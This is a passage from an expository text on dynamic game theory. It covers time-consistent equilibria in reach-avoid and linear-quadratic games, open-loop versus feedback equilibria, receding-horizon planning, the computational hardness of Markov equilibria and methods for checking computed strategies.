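With a fixed action, the error is proportional to the displacement, so the loss grows with the square of the displacement. With a linear rule that has the right slope, the error grows with the square of the displacement, so the loss grows with the fourth power. This is why the two loss columns in the table differ so much at x1 = 3.5.

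### When a single moment decides the cost

Anthony and colleagues study games in which each player wants to reach a target without first entering a danger zone. Let ℓ be the player's distance from the edge of the target, counted as negative inside it, and let g be the player's depth inside the danger zone, counted as negative outside it. The player's cost is

J = min over t of max{ℓ_t, g_0, …, g_t}.

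The cost is zero or less if the player reaches the target at some stage without having entered the danger zone. It equals the value of ℓ or g at a single stage, not a sum over all stages. That value might correspond to the closest approach to the target, or to the closest approach to the danger zone on the way there.

An earlier method, which Anthony and colleagues extend to these games, uses this. It first finds the decisive stage, called the pinch point. The linear-quadratic approximation then has a state cost only at that stage and a small effort cost at every stage.

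Suppose a car stays far from danger, and its values of ℓ at stages 0 to 4 are 3, 1, −1, 1 and 3. The pinch point is stage 2, where the car is inside the target, and the cost is −1. After stage 2, the approximation contains only the cost of effort, so the car drifts. But if the game restarts at stage 3, drifting gives a cost of 1, and the car could lower this cost by turning back. The plan is therefore time inconsistent, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The car may also drift into the danger zone.

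The repair is to find the decisive stage for every possible restart, by computing backwards

J_t = max{g_t, min{ℓ_t, J_{t+1}}}.

In the example, J is 3 at stage 4, 1 at stage 3 and −1 at the three earlier stages. Stages 2, 3 and 4 are each decisive for the game that restarts there, because J_t equals that stage's own ℓ. When the backward calculation reaches a decisive stage, it discards the cost-to-go from later stages and restarts from that stage's cost. Each action is then chosen for its effect on the next decisive stage, so the car turns back after passing the target.

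Anthony and colleagues ran both methods for a single vehicle from 100 random starting states.

| | Pinch-point method | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target safely | 93 | 88 |
| Also stayed safe afterwards | 63 | 78 |
| Average number of rounds | 33.9 | 18.6 |

The repaired method reached the target slightly less often but was much safer afterwards. Both methods stopped as soon as they found a safe path to the target. With more rounds, the repaired method found 84 paths that were safe throughout.

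In another simulation, an oncoming driver first tried to cause a collision and then cooperated. The other car could avoid a crash if the hostile phase lasted one second, but not if it lasted two. The method also found safe paths for two cars and a pedestrian at an intersection. These tests measure safety, but they do not move a player to a different state partway through the game and compare the computed strategy with the best one available from there.

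### Recomputing a plan at every stage

An open-loop equilibrium is often easier to compute than a feedback equilibrium. S K and colleagues explain that an open-loop equilibrium requires solving one optimization problem per player, whereas a feedback equilibrium requires solving a series of nested equilibrium problems, one for each stage. Many engineers therefore compute an open-loop plan, carry out only its first actions, observe the new state and plan again.

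In the two-stage game, both players would begin with −1.75, as in the open-loop equilibrium. Player 1 would then plan again and choose −x1/2, which is best from every x1. But the first-stage choices would no longer be an equilibrium, because each plan is calculated as if nobody will react to the state, and players who plan again do react to it. If player 2 knows that player 1 will plan again, player 2 can lower its cost from 6.13 to 5.51 by pushing by 1.05 instead of 1.75.

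Recomputing the open-loop equilibrium during play can also miss the influence one player has on another. In an example from Li and colleagues, player 2 wants to catch player 1, player 1 wants player 2 to be at the origin, and both want to limit their effort. In the open-loop equilibrium, player 1 stands still because player 2's actions are fixed and nothing player 1 does can change them. Every recomputed plan has player 1 standing still again.

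In the feedback equilibrium, player 1 lures player 2 toward the origin. Suppose both players start at 14 on a line and each has two moves. Player 1 moves to 9 while player 2 moves to 11, and player 2 then moves to 10. Player 1's cost after the start is 11² + 10² + 5² = 246, compared with 392 if both stay at 14.

### When recomputing is enough

If the open-loop and feedback paths are the same from every stage and state, the first action of each new open-loop plan matches the feedback rule. Recomputing the plan then reproduces the feedback equilibrium, so the result is strongly time consistent. According to *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025), the two paths are the same in a zero-sum game if it has an open-loop equilibrium and a feedback equilibrium that is unique in a strong sense.

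*To What Extent do Open-loop and Feedback Nash Equilibria Diverge* (Chiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) looks for such games among linear-quadratic ones in which each player controls only their own state but may care about everyone's. An open-loop player cannot affect the other players' states, so only the derivative of the cost with respect to the player's own state matters. Chiu and colleagues delete the rest of each state cost and prove that applying the feedback equations to what remains gives the open-loop equilibrium of the original game.

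If the deletion leaves the feedback rules unchanged, the two paths are the same from any initial state. This happens in the games without mixed cost terms that Cohen and Jian study. In the chase, by contrast, player 1's state cost depends only on player 2's position, so deleting that cost leaves player 1 with no reason to move.

If the deletion does change the rules, Chiu and colleagues bound the difference. Let K and L be the matrices of the feedback and open-loop rules at some stage. K solves an equation PK = S, in which P and S depend on the costs-to-go from the next stage. If the deletion changes P by at most p and S by at most s, and c is the size of P⁻¹, then

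‖L − K‖ ≤ c(‖K‖p + s)/(1 − cp),

as long as cp is less than 1. At the last stage, p and s are proportional to the size of the deleted terms. The possible error then builds up as we work backwards. In a ten-stage example, the bound is close to the true difference in the last few stages but far too high near the start.

Chiu and colleagues also sampled 10,000 two-player games with different state costs. Many had large deleted terms but almost identical rules, so large deleted terms do not by themselves mean that the paths differ. In two games they examined closely, the paths differed by at most 0.5% of the initial state in one and by up to 300% in the other. In further samples, the gap was larger on average when the players' state equations were less alike.

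### Keeping recomputed plans stable

Players in a game with no last stage can plan only a limited number of stages ahead. If they ignore the later stages, the state may not settle even though they keep replanning. Benenati and Grammatico (2025), in *Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games as Receding-Horizon Variational Inequalities*, solve this problem by adding the cost of all later stages to the cost of each plan.

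For open-loop plans, this added cost depends on both the state the player would actually reach and the state from which the other players expect to continue. These states differ if the player considers deviating, because the others would carry on with their fixed actions.

With this added cost, each short plan is the start of an equilibrium of the endless game, even with limits on states and actions. When the players plan again one stage later, the rest of the old plan is still a solution. If they select it, the state approaches its target, provided the plans end in a region where the limits no longer matter. This agreement between successive plans is a form of weak time consistency, but it does not make open-loop planning an equilibrium among players who know that everyone will plan again.

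Benenati and Grammatico also construct a feedback version, in which each player predicts that the others will follow their feedback rules from the next stage onwards. The rules of the infinite-horizon feedback equilibrium solve each of these planning problems if there are no limits on states or actions. If there are limits, those rules may no longer be an equilibrium, because one player can gain by driving the state to where another player's limits bind.

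In simulations of the open-loop method, a line of vehicles reached the desired speeds and distances without breaking any limits. Random errors in the added cost, with a variance of 1% of its largest coefficient, changed the path by about 2%. The open-loop method did not apply to a network of four power generators because one of its assumptions failed, but the feedback version did apply. In that network, adding the cost of later stages generally helped the system settle.

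### Learning from simulated play

Economists often study industries with many possible states, in which firms invest, enter and leave. An industry of eight firms, each at one of 20 quality levels, has about 2.2 million possible states, even if it does not matter which firm is at which level.

In 2001 Ariel Pakes and Paul McGuire published an algorithm that avoids solving for every state. It starts with guesses about the value of future states and simulates an industry. In the current state, each firm chooses the action that looks best given these guesses. The algorithm draws the next state at random, updates the values for the state just visited by averaging in the new outcome, and moves on. Play eventually settles into a recurring set of states, where the algorithm then spends its time.

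The accuracy of each estimate depends on how often the state is visited. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 10. After a million stages, the estimate for a state that occurs half the time has a standard error of about 0.014. For a state that occurs once in 10,000 stages, the standard error is 1, which may be larger than the difference between a good action and a bad one.

Chaim Fershtman and Pakes built this limitation into their 2012 definition of an experience-based equilibrium. In every state that play keeps returning to, players must choose the best actions given their estimates, and their estimates for the actions they take must match the average results. Their actions in other states need not be optimal.

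This is enough for surprises that the game's own randomness produces regularly, but it can leave other mistakes undiscovered. In the earlier example of a door with a prize behind it, if the player never opens the door and believes that opening it would only bring a loss of 1, the player never learns that this belief is wrong. Starting with optimistic estimates helps, because players then try actions before rejecting them.

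### Why there is no fast general method

A computer that can store every state may still take too long to find an equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-stage game is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. These problems always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that approximating a Markov perfect equilibrium is also in PPAD, so adding states does not move the problem into a harder class.

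In a one-stage game, a coarse correlated equilibrium is much easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, a common signal recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. But *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that finding one is PPAD-hard in infinite-horizon discounted games if the recommendations may depend only on the current state. This holds even for two players who take turns, and even if a rough approximation with a fixed error is enough. When players take turns, only one acts in each state, so a signal has no simultaneous actions to coordinate.

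That result concerns equilibria from every state, the requirement closest to strong time consistency. Daskalakis and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, which averages each player's possible gain over one distribution of initial states. Meeting it is just as hard if the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture is true, so giving up optimality in off-path states probably does not make the general problem easy.

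*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to games in which one player alone controls how the state changes and each player has only two actions. The problem becomes easy if, in addition, only the other players' actions affect the payoffs. It also becomes easier if a single random draw at the start may fix everyone's rules for the whole game, but the recommendations then depend on that draw as well as the state.

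Letting rules depend on the stage also helps, because we can then work backwards and quickly find a coarse correlated equilibrium of each one-stage game. Daskalakis and colleagues note that players who have to learn the game from play cannot learn strategies that are in equilibrium from every state, since they may hardly ever see some states. They can learn an equilibrium for a given distribution of initial states, and the number of simulated games required grows only in proportion to the number of players.

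*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) explains that the amount of data needed by V-learning, another family of methods, depends on the largest number of actions any one player has. With ten players and five actions each, that number is 5, while there are almost ten million combinations of actions. However, the strategies it produces depend on the history of play.

All these hardness results concern the worst case, so they do not rule out fast methods for particular kinds of games, such as linear-quadratic games with finitely many stages.

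### Checking a computed equilibrium

It is much easier to check strategies than to find them. If the other players' rules are fixed, finding one player's best reply is an ordinary control problem. The definition that Daskalakis and colleagues use for approximate equilibria from every state suggests a measure, namely the most that any player could gain from any state. In a large game, we can estimate it from a sample:

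1. Choose a set of stages and off-path states. Include small displacements from the path, large ones, and states that result when one player deviates for several stages.
2. From each state, compute the cost to each player if everyone follows the strategies.
3. Holding the others' rules fixed, compute each player's best reply from that state to the end of the game, and its cost.
4. Subtract the second cost from the first. Report the largest difference, along with the player, stage and state where it occurs.

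Here are the results for four sets of strategies in the two-stage game, with x1 ranging from 0 to 8:

| Strategies | Largest gain from x0 = 7 | Largest gain from x1 between 0 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Open-loop plan, never recomputed | 0 | 10.1 |
| Open-loop plan, recomputed at each stage | 0.61 | 0 |
| Threat equilibrium | 0 | 882 |

The threat equilibrium would pass a check made only from the initial state, and the recomputed plan would pass a check of only the second stage.

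A result of zero does not prove that the strategies pass. The program may have missed the best reply, especially if it searches only for small improvements. The sample may also have missed the bad states. If 1% of states are bad, 300 independent draws will miss all of them about 5% of the time. Other players may steer the game toward those states, so it helps to search for the states with the largest gains as well as sampling at random.

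The single-stage test takes less computation, and it also gives a guarantee when the game is small enough to check every state. If no player can gain more than δ by changing one action at any stage and state, no player can gain more than δ times the number of remaining stages by changing their whole strategy. In an endless game with discount factor b, the limit is δ/(1 − b). With b = 0.99, single-stage gains of 0.01 could add up to 1.
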